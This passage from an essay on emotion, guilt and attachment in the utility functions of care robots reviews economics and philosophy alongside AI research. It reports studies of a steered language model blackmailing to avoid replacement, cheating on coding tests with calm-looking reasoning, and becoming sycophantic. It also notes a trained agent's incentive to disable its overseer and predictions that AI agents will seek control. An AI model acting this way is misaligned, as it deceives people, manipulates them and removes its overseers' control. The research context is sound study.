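| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| Trained with $\kappa=0$ | 20 | 87.5 |
| Trained with $\kappa=0.5$ | 65.9 | 67 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the large drop for the agent with $\kappa$ at 0 as a self-interested response to higher personal stakes. But the agent is in the car in both cases, and its training formula has no term for relatives. The effect must have another source, perhaps what GPT-4o had already learned about families.

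When asked about a car that always protects its passengers, the same agent gave an average of 0 with a family member on board. It therefore mostly refused to buy either car, so simple loyalty doesn't explain the drop either. The spread of its answers about the life-saving car suggests that it answered 100 in about a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest. It also gave saving more lives the highest possible rating for appropriateness in both cases. Like the Japanese students who would push a stranger to save their brothers, it gave different answers about what is right and what it would do.

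The family effect is therefore large but hard to interpret. It does show that one word about a relationship can change a trained agent's answer by 67.5 points, even though nobody assigned that relationship a weight.

### Changing a model's internal emotion representations

Researchers have found that adding an emotional appeal to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career", can also influence a language model's behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, where they also changed the representations of emotion inside a model.

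Researchers at Anthropic studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a language model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate", and recorded its activity as it read the stories back. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result, an "emotion vector", is the pattern that distinguishes that emotion from the others.

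The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentions taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels, even though only the number in the prompt changes.

The researchers tested whether a vector influences behaviour by adding it to the model's internal activity or subtracting it, which they call steering. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and they calculated an Elo score for each, as in chess rankings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would have a 77% chance after the first change and a 15% chance after the second.

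The most striking experiments involved misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In another, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is really possible, and it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The table shows how often it blackmailed or cheated when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity:

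| Change | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning looked calm, so someone who read only the text would have missed the steering's influence.

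The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version was too good at recognising the scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the released model rarely blackmails anyone. The company also stresses that the findings do not show whether the model feels anything.

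Negative emotions had mixed effects on the model's behavior. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and subtracting "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model had fewer scruples. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten with. The rate of blackmail alone could therefore be a misleading measure of the model's safety.

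### Warmth without a lasting bond

The results for the "loving" vector are more relevant to an agent that looks after people. Adding it made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with people when it shouldn't. One user believed his paintings predicted disasters. Normally, the model suggested he was remembering the coincidences and forgetting the misses. With the "loving" vector added, it encouraged him to treat his ability as a gift. Subtracting the vector made the model blunter, and reducing warmth generally made it harsher.

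If an agent's decisions are programmed as a weighted sum, a designer could raise the weight on affection without changing the agent's duty of honesty. In the language model that Sofroniew and colleagues studied, changing one representation altered both the model's warmth and its willingness to correct someone. They suggest training models to combine honest disagreement with warmth, but they did not test this.

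The "loving" vector also differs from attachment. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and any character in a story. The model can use earlier parts of a conversation to produce warmth again at each step. The researchers found no lasting emotional state but could not rule one out. Nothing in these experiments corresponds to a number stored with one patient's record.

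### Measuring an influence that nobody declared

Moral Coppélia's code specifies the weight on its emotional-state term, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no declared weight for desperation. The 5% in the steering experiments is a setting the researchers chose. It raised the rate of blackmail by 50 percentage points and the rate of cheating on the list task by 70, so researchers have to measure the influence of such a representation separately for each kind of decision.

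Steering only partly measures how much the "desperate" representation influences the model in ordinary use. Adding it shows what an unusually strong representation can do, which may be more than it normally does. Subtracting it comes closer to measuring its normal influence. Blackmail fell from 22% to 0% when it was subtracted, which suggests that this influence matters. However, subtraction might also push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. The researchers therefore also compared six versions of the blackmail prompt without steering, running each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activity, as expected if the representation also matters in unsteered runs.

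For attachment, a designer could use the repeated fire simulation, again with success chances of 0.9 for the patient and 0.5 for the other room. If the robot stays with its patient when there are six strangers in the other room but leaves when there are seven, it acts as if her closeness weight were between about 3.3 and 3.9.

The robot might instead be acting on a fixed bonus of between 2.1 and 2.6 for going to its patient. The two explanations fit its behavior equally well until thicker smoke cuts both chances to a tenth. A robot with a closeness weight would then still leave its patient for seven strangers, but one with a fixed bonus would stay until there were more than 40. If a trained robot did neither, no single weight or bonus would describe its attachment, and the designer would have to test it in every kind of emergency it might face.

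## Can emotion be a utility term?

Comparing a closeness weight with a fixed bonus assumes that a number can represent how an attachment influences a choice. Several economists and philosophers doubt that a number can do this for emotions in general. Others think a machine's utility function must include affect to match human moral judgement at all.

### The argument from variety

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, start from the law of requisite variety in cybernetics, the study of control systems. Under this law, a system needs enough different responses to cope with the different problems it meets. A heater without a cooling function, for example, can't hold a room at 20 degrees in summer.

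They apply the law to utility functions. Suppose people judge two cases differently because of how they feel about them, but no variable in the machine's function differs between the two. The function then gives both cases the same value, so it gets at least one wrong. An attacker could search for such pairs and use them to make the machine do something most people would find unethical.

Aliman and Kester conclude that a function of outcomes alone has too little variety. They replace it with one that depends on who is judging:

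$$U_x(s,a,s')=v_x\big(m_x((s,a,s'),B_x,P_x,E_x)\big)$$

Here action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and $x$ is the person judging. The function $m_x$ gives that person's mental state, which depends on bodily signals ($B_x$), past experience ($P_x$) and sensory input ($E_x$). Affect enters through $B_x$. The function $v_x$ turns the mental state into a number.

Suppose a hospital robot comforts a dying man by telling him that his estranged son is on the way. If the designer describes the outcome only as "comforted", the robot's statement has the same value whether it is true or false. The new function can distinguish the two cases, but so can a function of outcomes if the designer describes the false case as "comforted by a lie". The argument shows that a utility function has to represent the differences people care about, but it doesn't yet show that one of its variables has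 to be a feeling.

A feeling is indispensable only if verdicts change with it while every other feature of the case stays the same. This happens when someone judges the same lie more harshly after a bad night's sleep. A program built to predict people's verdicts would need their mood as an input, but a robot that is supposed to choose well would not.

Here too, the affect in the formula belongs to the people who judge the machine, so the argument does not support giving the robot itself a guilt variable.

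To combine the judgements of a whole society, Aliman and Kester propose a kind of vote:

$$U_{\text{total}}(s,a,s')=\sum_{n}\sum_{i}w_i^n f_i^n(C_i)$$

Each $C_i$ is a group of related measurements, which might be affective, cultural or legal. Person $n$ chooses a function $f_i^n$ for each group and gives it a weight $w_i^n$. Each person's weights add up to 1, but the formula doesn't limit the range of the functions, so people with equal weights can still have unequal influence. Aliman and Kester left experiments to future work, so their paper doesn't show whether adding affect would make a machine's verdicts more acceptable.

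### Emotion changes how options look

The economist Gary Becker and others treated guilt as a cost that a person weighs against the benefits of an action. Elster (1998), in *Emotions and Economic Theory*, asked how emotion and self-interest interact when they motivate different actions. He objected to the cost model because an emotion also affects how a person weighs the options, including the cost of the emotion itself.

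Elster's example is a pill that erases guilt. Suppose someone would gain 5 by stealing a book but would feel guilt worth −8, so he doesn't steal it. If a pill that costs 1 removes the guilt, buying the pill and stealing the book is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the cost model predicts that he will do both. Elster thought that anyone guilt could deter would refuse the pill, because taking it in order to steal would seem as bad as stealing.

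A designer can add a second guilt penalty of −8 for taking the pill, which lowers the plan's utility to −4. But the robot may have other ways to escape guilt, such as deleting its memory of the theft or lowering its own guilt variable, and the designer would have to foresee every one. A constraint against the robot tampering with its own emotions would probably be safer.

Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, distinguish emotions that people expect from emotions that they feel while choosing. An investor may expect to be disappointed if a share she buys falls. That expectation fits easily into a utility function, because it concerns a consequence of buying. She may also feel afraid as she thinks about the fall, and she might learn something about her own tastes from this fear. But her mood may come from a television programme in the background, and if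 that mood changes her decision, she isn't choosing by the consequences.

Emotion can also change how much a probability matters. In an experiment that Rick and Loewenstein describe, the amount people would pay to avoid losing $20 depended strongly on how likely the loss was, but the amount they would pay to avoid an electric shock hardly depended on its probability. Adding a constant for dread to the value of the shock would not reproduce this, since the formula would still multiply the total by the probability.

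If simulated fear made the robot in the burning ward ignore its chances of success in both rooms, it would simply compare one life with five. It would then go to its patient only if her closeness weight were above 5, instead of above about 2.8. Fear would then make the robot less partial, although its attachment had not changed.

### A cost of resisting the feeling

Two economists answered this kind of objection by giving emotion a system of its own. In Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's *Animal Spirits* (2004), an affective system responds to emotions and drives, while a deliberative system assesses options by the person's broader goals. The person needs willpower to do anything other than what the affective system wants most. In simplified form, the person chooses the option $x$ with the highest value of:

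$$V(x)=U(x)-h\,[M(x^*)-M(x)]$$

$U(x)$ is the value of the option to the deliberative system and $M(x)$ is its pull on the affective system. The option with the strongest pull is $x^*$, so the term in brackets is the pull that the person has to resist. Resisting one unit of pull lowers the person's utility by $h$, which rises with stress or tiredness.

Suppose a patient has insulted a nurse. Answering him gently has a deliberative value of 0.8 and an affective pull of 0.2. Snapping at him has a value of 0.3 and a pull of 0.9. Then:

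$$V(\text{gentle})=0.8-0.7h,\qquad V(\text{snap})=0.3$$

Early in the shift, when $h$ is 0.4, being gentle scores 0.52 and snapping scores 0.3. After fourteen hours, $h$ is 1 and being gentle scores only 0.1, so she snaps.

Philosophers have reached similar designs by studying a puzzle about willpower. Someone who resists a desire seems to want most to give in and also to want most to resist, which is impossible if a single ranking covers all their desires. Sripada resolves this in *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind* by dividing motivation into separate systems. This division also helps explain why people knowingly act against their own interest, which is the subject of Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996).

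The formula is closer to a sum of feelings than it looks. $M(x^*)$ is the same for every option, so it drops out when the person compares them. Choosing by $V(x)$ therefore gives the same result as choosing by:

$$U(x)+h\,M(x)$$

*A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) confirms that a single-self model can reproduce the choices of this kind of model, but the weight means something different in each. If the nurse snaps after fourteen hours, a reader of the plain sum might conclude that she cares less about the patient than she did that morning. In Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's model, she cares as much as before but finds it harder to act on that care.

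So the reply handles emotions that strengthen a temptation, but it handles distorted beliefs less well because the deliberative system still has to know the options and their probabilities. Embrey prefers models in which an impulsive self sometimes acts without considering consequences, with a probability that depends on the person and the situation. This may be more realistic, but a care robot doesn't get tired, and few people would want one that simulated exhaustion and lost its temper with patients.

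### Guilt depends on what people expected

Guilt and anger can differ between two cases with the same outcome. A patient who spends Sunday alone may be content if nobody had promised to visit, but hurt if her son had promised to come. A utility function that assigns values only to outcomes would give both Sundays the same value.

Psychological game theory removes this restriction by letting a player's utility depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, use it to define guilt as the discomfort of letting someone down. They first measure how far person $j$'s payoff $m_j$ falls short of what $j$ expected before the game started:

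$$D_j=\max\{0,\;E_j[m_j]-m_j\}$$

Player $i$ may not be to blame for all of it. The part due to $i$, written $G_{ij}$, is $D_j$ minus the smallest disappointment that $i$ could have brought about, given what everyone else did. Player $i$ then tries to maximise the expected value of:

$$u_i=m_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_{ij}\,G_{ij}$$

The parameter $\theta_{ij}$ measures how sensitive $i$ is to guilt towards $j$. If a visit from her son would have been worth 10 to a mother, he lets her down by 10 when he stays at home if she was sure he would come, and by 0 if she expected nothing. The theory therefore answers the objection that beliefs can't enter a utility function.

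A guilt-averse agent can act in unattractive ways. Suppose two patients need a care robot's company equally and the robot has 40 minutes. One patient expects 30 minutes, while the other expects 10 because the staff have always neglected her. If the robot gives each of them 20 minutes, it lets the first patient down by 10 minutes. If it gives them 30 and 10, it lets nobody down, so the guilt term rewards it for continuing the neglect.

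Guilt can also make an agent too cautious for the other person's good. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann chooses between a safe action that gives Bob $5 and a risky one that gives him $0 or $12 with equal probability. Her own payoff is the same either way. If Bob thinks she will take the risk, he expects $6 on average. The risky action lets him down by $6 half the time, an average of $3, whereas the safe one always lets him down by $1. Ann therefore plays safe, although this gives Bob $1 less on average.

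Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define "guilt from blame", which depends on how far the other person thinks the player meant to let them down. In their example, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2. If only one of them steals, the thief gets all of it. Ordinary guilt subtracts $2\theta$ from the thief's utility, so both can be expected to abstain if $\theta$ is above 1. Guilt from blame can be weaker, because Cleo sees that her money is gone but not who took it. At least one of the two would get no more than half the blame, and that person steals if $\theta$ is below 2. A robot that felt only guilt from blame might treat patients well only when someone could trace neglect back to it.

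Anger fits into the same framework. In *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* (2019), Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith model players who become frustrated when they can no longer get what they expected and may then give up money to hurt someone else. Whether they hurt a particular person can depend on whom they blame.

The emotional-state term in Moral Coppélia has one stored belief about guilt for each action. To use Battigalli and Dufwenberg's term instead, the program would need to estimate what each patient expects and recalculate the guilt whenever that changed. It would also need a safeguard, because the formula takes expectations from before the game starts, but a robot that works on a ward for years could lower its future guilt by teaching its patients to expect very little.

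### Regret can make preferences circular

Regret raises a related problem, because it depends on what else the agent could have chosen. Rick and Loewenstein illustrate this with three gambles. The three states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Gamble B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Gamble C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each gamble pays $20 on average. Suppose someone's regret is the square of the amount by which the other gamble would have paid more, so one large shortfall produces more regret than two half its size. Choosing A over B risks a regret of 100 in each of the first two states, a total of 200, while choosing B over A risks a regret of 400 in the third. She therefore prefers A to B and, by the same calculation, B to C and C to A.

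An agent with these preferences might pay a little to exchange A for C, then C for B, and then B for A, and end up with A again but less money. Standard expected utility theory rules out such a cycle. If all three gambles are on offer and the agent compares each with the best payoff in each state, their regrets tie at 500. The agent's regret about a gamble thus depends on the other gambles on offer, so no single stored number can represent it.

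People also predict regret badly. Rick and Loewenstein describe a study in a subway station that compared passengers who imagined missing a train with passengers who had just missed one. The first group expected to feel more regret if they missed the train by one minute than by five, but the second group felt about the same regret either way. A robot that learned its expected feelings from human predictions could learn the same mistake.

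### Looking away

An agent that scores its own expected feelings may find that it feels better if it ignores people in trouble. Suppose a robot passes a patient who is crying. It can help her, which scores 0.8 on morality and 0.6 on feeling, because her distress will upset it for a while. It can also look away, which scores 0.5 on morality and 0.8 on feeling. With a weight of 0.3 on morality and 0.7 on feeling:

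$$\text{help}=0.3(0.8)+0.7(0.6)=0.66$$

$$\text{look away}=0.3(0.5)+0.7(0.8)=0.71$$

The robot looks away, and would help only if the weight on morality were above 0.4. The term for the agent's own feelings was meant to make the robot more caring, but such a term rewards any action that improves those feelings, and turning away from other people's pain is often the easiest one.

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson tested whether human empathy works like this. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), he and his colleagues had 44 women watch someone called Elaine, who appeared to be receiving electric shocks and reacting badly. Each participant could offer to take her place. Those who refused could stop watching in the "easy escape" condition, but expected to watch the remaining shocks in the "difficult escape" condition.

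Batson and his colleagues varied empathy by telling participants that Elaine's values and interests were similar to their own or different. These are the shares who offered to take the shocks:

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine is different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine is similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

People who only want to end their own distress would help if they otherwise had to keep watching, and leave if they could. The participants who thought Elaine was different from them roughly did this. Most of those who thought she was similar helped even when leaving was easy, which suggests that they cared about what happened to her. Each group had only eleven people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a second experiment that varied the emotion in another way showed a similar pattern.

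The robot's emotional-state term could be defended on the grounds that leaving the room doesn't erase the memory of Elaine, so empathic participants may have helped because they expected to feel guilty later. In the example of the crying patient, the robot would also help if later guilt lowered its feeling score for looking away to below about 0.73.

Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker examined this explanation in *Altruism or Psychological Escape?* (2009). They led some participants to believe that they would soon forget about a person in need. Participants who felt strong empathy still tended to help. It is hard to rule out every other self-interested explanation, such as the pleasure of having helped. But a robot's memory can actually be erased. If its designers reset its guilt every night, a robot that serves its own feelings would have less reason to help anyone shortly before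 the reset.

A designer can avoid this problem by attaching the term to the patient's welfare. Suppose her welfare will be 0.9 if the robot helps and 0.2 if it looks away. With the same weights as before:

$$\text{help}=0.3(0.8)+0.7(0.9)=0.87$$

$$\text{look away}=0.3(0.5)+0.7(0.2)=0.29$$

Helping is now the better choice at any positive weights, because it scores higher on both terms. The robot can still use a simulated feeling to notice that she needs help, but making the feeling stop doesn't raise the score.

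### Counting the same wrong twice

Guilt often arises because an action is wrong. If the duty score already contains that wrong, adding guilt counts it again.

Suppose a robot has promised to sit with one patient and then finds another in pain. Going to the second patient does 0.5 worth of good, and breaking the promise counts −0.4, so going has a duty score of 0.1. Staying has a score of 0, so the robot should go. If it also subtracts 0.4 for the guilt it expects over the broken promise, going drops to −0.3 and the robot stays. The promise now counts for twice as much, even though neither the promise nor the pain has changed.

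If guilt doubled every wrong in this way, it would only change the balance between wrongs and benefits, and the designer could correct it by lowering one weight. But an agent may feel guilty about some wrongs and not others. A robot that expects guilt when it bruises someone, but none when it leaves someone lying in pain, will give extra weight to harmful acts but not to harmful neglect, and this difference would not appear in its list of duties.

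*We Can Do This the Easy Way or the Hard Way* (Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2006) offers material for a defence. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue point out that people who give in to temptation can "pay twice". A dieter who overeats harms her health and also feels guilty while eating. They argue that a government should count emotional costs like any other costs when it chooses a policy. On this view, the wrong and the guilt are separate harms, so it is right to add both.

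The defence works for beings that suffer from guilt, but in a program that feels nothing, the guilt variable represents no second harm. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue also explain that people need guilt because they tend to give too little weight to later consequences, and guilt makes them feel some of the harm in advance. A designer can program a robot to give later consequences the right weight directly, without making it feel bad now.

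Feelings may still carry information that the list of duties lacks. Rick and Loewenstein describe a card game that Bechara and colleagues used to study people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Two decks paid $100 per card but contained occasional large losses, so anyone who kept drawing from them lost money overall. The other two paid $50 per card and were safer. Players with and without the damage avoided the risky decks after a large loss, but those with it returned sooner and often went bankrupt, even though they understood the game. Bechara and colleagues concluded that these players lacked the fear that would have kept them away. Later critics disputed this interpretation.

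If a feeling can indicate something the explicit score has missed, a designer could count only the part of the feeling that the score doesn't account for. Suppose the robot's guilt is normally half the size of the wrong in its duty score. The broken promise counts −0.4 and produces the expected guilt of 0.2, so the extra term is zero. A comforting lie breaks no duty on the robot's list but produces a guilt of 0.3. The program would count that 0.3 or, better, report it to a person who could decide whether to add honesty to the list.

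### Does the agent help for the right reason?

Even an agent that always helps may do so for a reason people would find disappointing. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If the thought of other people being tortured makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy. If it makes you feel no worse but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. Helping out of sympathy can improve your own welfare, whereas commitment may lead you to choose something you expect to make you worse off.

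Sen objected that economists used one ranking to represent both a person's choices and their welfare. He tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. When A complains, B asks which one A would have taken. "The smaller one", says A, and B replies that A has got what he wanted. A ranking of apples can't explain A's complaint, because he would take the small apple out of politeness but doesn't want B to leave it to him. The explanation has to include who chose, which a function like Aliman and Kester's $U_x(s,a,s')$ can represent.

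Part of Sen's criticism does not apply to Moral Coppélia. The agent's duty score is separate from its own goals and expected feelings, so it can choose an action that scores badly on those two terms. Pontier and his co-authors call the total "expected satisfaction", but the formula does not require the agent to be more satisfied when it does its duty.

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would justify saving her by a principle that allows people to save their wives in such situations. Williams thought that if the man were moved by this principle as well as by the thought that she was his wife, he would have had "one thought too many". His wife might hope that her being his wife would be enough to motivate him.

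In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories*, published the same year, Michael Stocker described a hospital patient whose friend Smith visits him again. The patient is grateful until Smith says he came because he thought it was his duty. Smith means it, and the visit now seems to lack something. Stocker thought that when an ethical theory gives people reasons they could not act on in a friendship, it separates their motives from their justifications.

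### Motives and justifications

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton replies by separating how an agent decides from what justifies the way it lives. His "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to live in the way that leads to the best outcomes, but doesn't try to calculate them before every decision. Such a person can love someone directly, since people who love in this way may do more good than people who constantly check whether their love is useful. The sophisticated consequentialist would still change the way he lives if he came to think it wasn't morally defensible.

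Railton's example is Juan, who pays for an extra trip to see his wife because she seems unhappy. He could have given the money to a charity to build a well in a drought-stricken village. The gift might have done more good, so this trip may be wrong by consequentialist standards. But if Juan were the sort of person who would leave his wife unhappy to give the money away, he might do less good over his life.

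A designer could build this into a robot by testing a disposition in advance, such as staying close to a frightened patient. If the disposition does well across many simulated wards, the robot can follow it without recalculating each time, though it will sometimes make the worse choice, as Juan did. The designer also has to decide which situations, probably including fires, should make the robot start calculating again.

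Another reply is that utility doesn't describe motives. As Embrey explains, modern utility theory starts from preferences. If a person's preferences are complete and consistent enough, she acts as though she were maximising a utility function, whatever goes on in her head. If a woman tries to save her husband instead of five strangers, at the same odds as in the burning ward, an observer can give him a weight above 2.8 even if she multiplied nothing and thought only of him.

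*Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) argues that describing the experience of making a choice is compatible with a theory on which expected rewards determine that choice. For example, someone choosing between the stairs and a faster but unreliable elevator may imagine using each in turn.

This reply works better for models of people than for programs. Embrey points out that treating someone as a utility maximiser leaves their decision process in a black box. But a robot that runs Moral Coppélia's formula does multiply its expected guilt by a weight, so the formula describes how it decides. If a patient asks why it is sitting with her, "because otherwise I would expect more guilt" could be an accurate answer. The reply still works for agents trained from rewards or text, because weights fitted to their choices only summarise those choices.

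### Which objections apply to closeness weights

Since a closeness weight contains no term for how the agent will feel, the objections affect it differently:

| Objection | Sum that includes the agent's feelings | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion changes how options look | Applies if feelings enter only as costs and benefits | Applies only if attachment also distorts the agent's beliefs |
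| Guilt and anger depend on beliefs | Applies if each action has one fixed feeling | Does not apply |
| The agent can avoid distress by looking away | Applies | Does not apply |
| A wrong counts twice | Applies if the feeling repeats a listed duty | Applies only if a duty already covers the relationship |
| The agent helps for the wrong reason | Applies strongly | Applies weakly |

A robot with a closeness weight gains nothing by looking away, because the patient is just as badly off when the robot can't see her. But it can still count a relationship twice. Suppose its duty score already gives it 0.5 for staying with a patient in its care. In the burning ward, the closeness weight needed for it to choose her over the five strangers then falls from about 2.8 to 2.2. If a designer set the weight at 2.5 expecting the robot to leave her, it would stay instead.

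Sen's distinction is not a problem for either design as long as nobody treats the total score as the agent's own welfare. Williams's point is harder to apply. A robot that gives its patient a high weight responds directly to her danger, which is closer to what the wife hoped for than a robot designed to avoid guilt. But adding a governor that checks whether rescuing the patient is permissible would introduce the extra thought that Williams disliked. That thought may be a fault in a husband, but many people would want the check in a machine that could leave five people in a fire.

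## Should an artificial agent favour those it is attached to?

A closeness weight of 3 would send the care robot to the one patient it knows and leave five strangers in the fire. The robot would be working as designed, but the fact that people favour their relatives doesn't settle whether anyone should design it that way.

### Why a bond might count

Care ethics starts from relationships of dependence rather than general rules. Pontier and colleagues follow the political theorist Joan Tronto, one of its best-known writers, in holding that care is good only when it is personal. A robot that knows a patient is afraid of being lifted will handle her better than one that follows the same procedure with everybody.

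But "personal" can mean knowing someone well or putting her first. *Love for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) separates the two in a design for chatbots. "Particularity" is an estimate of one user's state, built from past conversations, while "caring" is giving that user a larger share of something scarce. Tronto's point mainly supports particularity. In the burning ward, the robot's 0.9 chance of saving its patient already takes into account its knowledge of how to move her. If the other room held a single stranger with a 0.5 chance of being saved, even a robot with no attachment would go to its patient.

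Relationships may also create special duties. Parents owe their own children things they don't owe other children, and three years of care might create a similar duty to a patient. But a long attachment doesn't always justify acting on it. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* describes a hypothetical case in which a woman, Karen, has lived with a robot dinosaur for years. When a car is about to hit the robot and a child, she saves the robot instead of the child. Her bond explains the choice, but she should have saved the child.

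The duty may also belong to someone other than the robot. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes four duties (loyalty, care, good faith and candour) from the law on people who manage others' affairs and assigns them to the developers of AI assistants. Similarly, the hospital may owe the patient something after three years. But it also has duties to the five people it admitted that evening, so owing her something doesn't show that she should come first.

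A better argument is that no manual lists every way a patient can get into trouble, and an agent that cares what happens to her can look for a remedy nobody thought to specify. But an agent that cared equally about everyone would have the same advantage.

### A mother's attachment to her child

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants to build a parent's attachment into machines more intelligent than people. At a conference in August 2025, he predicted that AI agents would try to stay alive and gain control, and said that developers should give them "maternal instincts". His reason was that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

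Hinton returned to the idea in Tenerife in October 2026, as ABC Color reported in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said even an AI able to rewrite its own code should not want to remove this drive. A mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

This argument works only for some designs. An agent that values the baby's welfare has a reason not to delete the instinct, because the baby would later be worse off. But an agent that serves its own feelings, as Moral Coppélia does through its emotional-state term, would have a reason to delete the instinct.

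The proposal also leaves open who the baby is. Hinton wants AI to care more about us than about itself. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' equation, this requires a high $\gamma$, the weight on other people's welfare relative to the agent's own, but not a $\phi$, the extra concern for a particular individual. A robot that regarded all six patients as its children would go to the five, but it might leave them if it regarded only the sixth as its child.

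In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré objects that the science behind the maternal instinct is doubtful. Many women don't bond with their baby immediately, and research suggests that the connection often develops over time. She also traces the idea to religious stereotypes and gender bias. This weakens Hinton's comparison with mothers more than his proposal, since developers could try to train an AI to care even if mothers have no such instinct. But mothers are a less reliable example than Hinton suggests.

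Another problem is that parents overrule their babies. A machine with a mother's attitude might keep pressing the religious patient to take his antibiotic, as a mother would with a sick child.

Other researchers share the aim but not the metaphor. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel called such models "amoral" rather than evil and said that developers should make them care about humanity. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses the roles, so that humans would be the parents and would gradually loosen their control as the AI matured.

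None of this provides a method, and researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put human safety first, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* points out. Hinton has called his idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

### An attempt to make the proposal precise

In the preprint *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his small simulated world, a "child" network can bring water to thirsty people or work on a task of its own. A "mother" network trains it to consider other people and then leaves. Balogh wanted to know whether the child would still help when its own task became more rewarding.

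A penalty for neglecting people isn't enough. The child gets a reward of 3 for serving someone. With a penalty of 100 for neglect, it still neglects people when the reward for its own task exceeds 103. Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small factor fails too. With a factor of 0.5, the agent chooses the harm for a single reward above 36, and with a factor of 0.01, for a reward above about 3,400. A closeness weight on human beings would have the same weakness. A penalty is safe only if the agent's values always lie between known limits $-M$ and $M$, and the penalty is larger than $2M$.

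Balogh therefore bans harmful actions with a constraint he calls a veto. If every action does some harm, the child may choose only among the least harmful. The veto also blocks an action that is harmless now but leaves only harmful options later.

The experiments offer some support for the argument that rules don't cover every situation. Sometimes the water was poisoned, and nobody had shown the child what to do about it. In every run where the child still had two steps left, it replaced the water so that it could serve the person safely.

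But the child's care was reliable only when it was impersonal. A child that had learned about "Anna" and "Béla" by name failed a new person, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh solved this by describing each situation through roles, such as whether somebody needs help and how much time is left. Values learned with two people then worked without further training in a world of 128 people. Balogh made a mother's concern precise by removing her attachment to a particular child, so this artificial child looks after whoever is thirsty.

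His rule would be little help in the burning ward. When an action affects several people, the child judges it by the person who comes off worst. Whichever room the robot enters, someone in the other room comes off badly, and if it stays in the corridor, someone still does. If these failures count as equally serious, the veto permits all three actions, and the robot's own reward determines which it takes.

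The results also don't confirm Hinton's claim that a caring machine would want to keep caring. When Balogh gave the child a switch that disabled its mother during training, the child had an incentive to use it whenever the reward for serving people was less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. He has no general result on whether a fully trained child would keep its veto if given the ability to remove it.

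### The case for impartiality

Pontier and Hoorn write that human behaviour is far from ideal, partly because people are bad at making impartial decisions. They give this as a reason to build moral machines, which they expect to do better. A machine that gave more weight to people it was close to would have the same fault. Their own program could be personal without favouring anyone, because they wanted it to learn each patient's preferences, and it could do this for everyone on the ward.

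*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that is disinterested and dispassionate but bases its advice on the user's principles. If a user believes in putting family first, the advisor would presumably help him do so without having favourites itself. This may suit an advisor with one user, but a robot caring for six patients on a ward could be given conflicting principles, each putting a different patient first.

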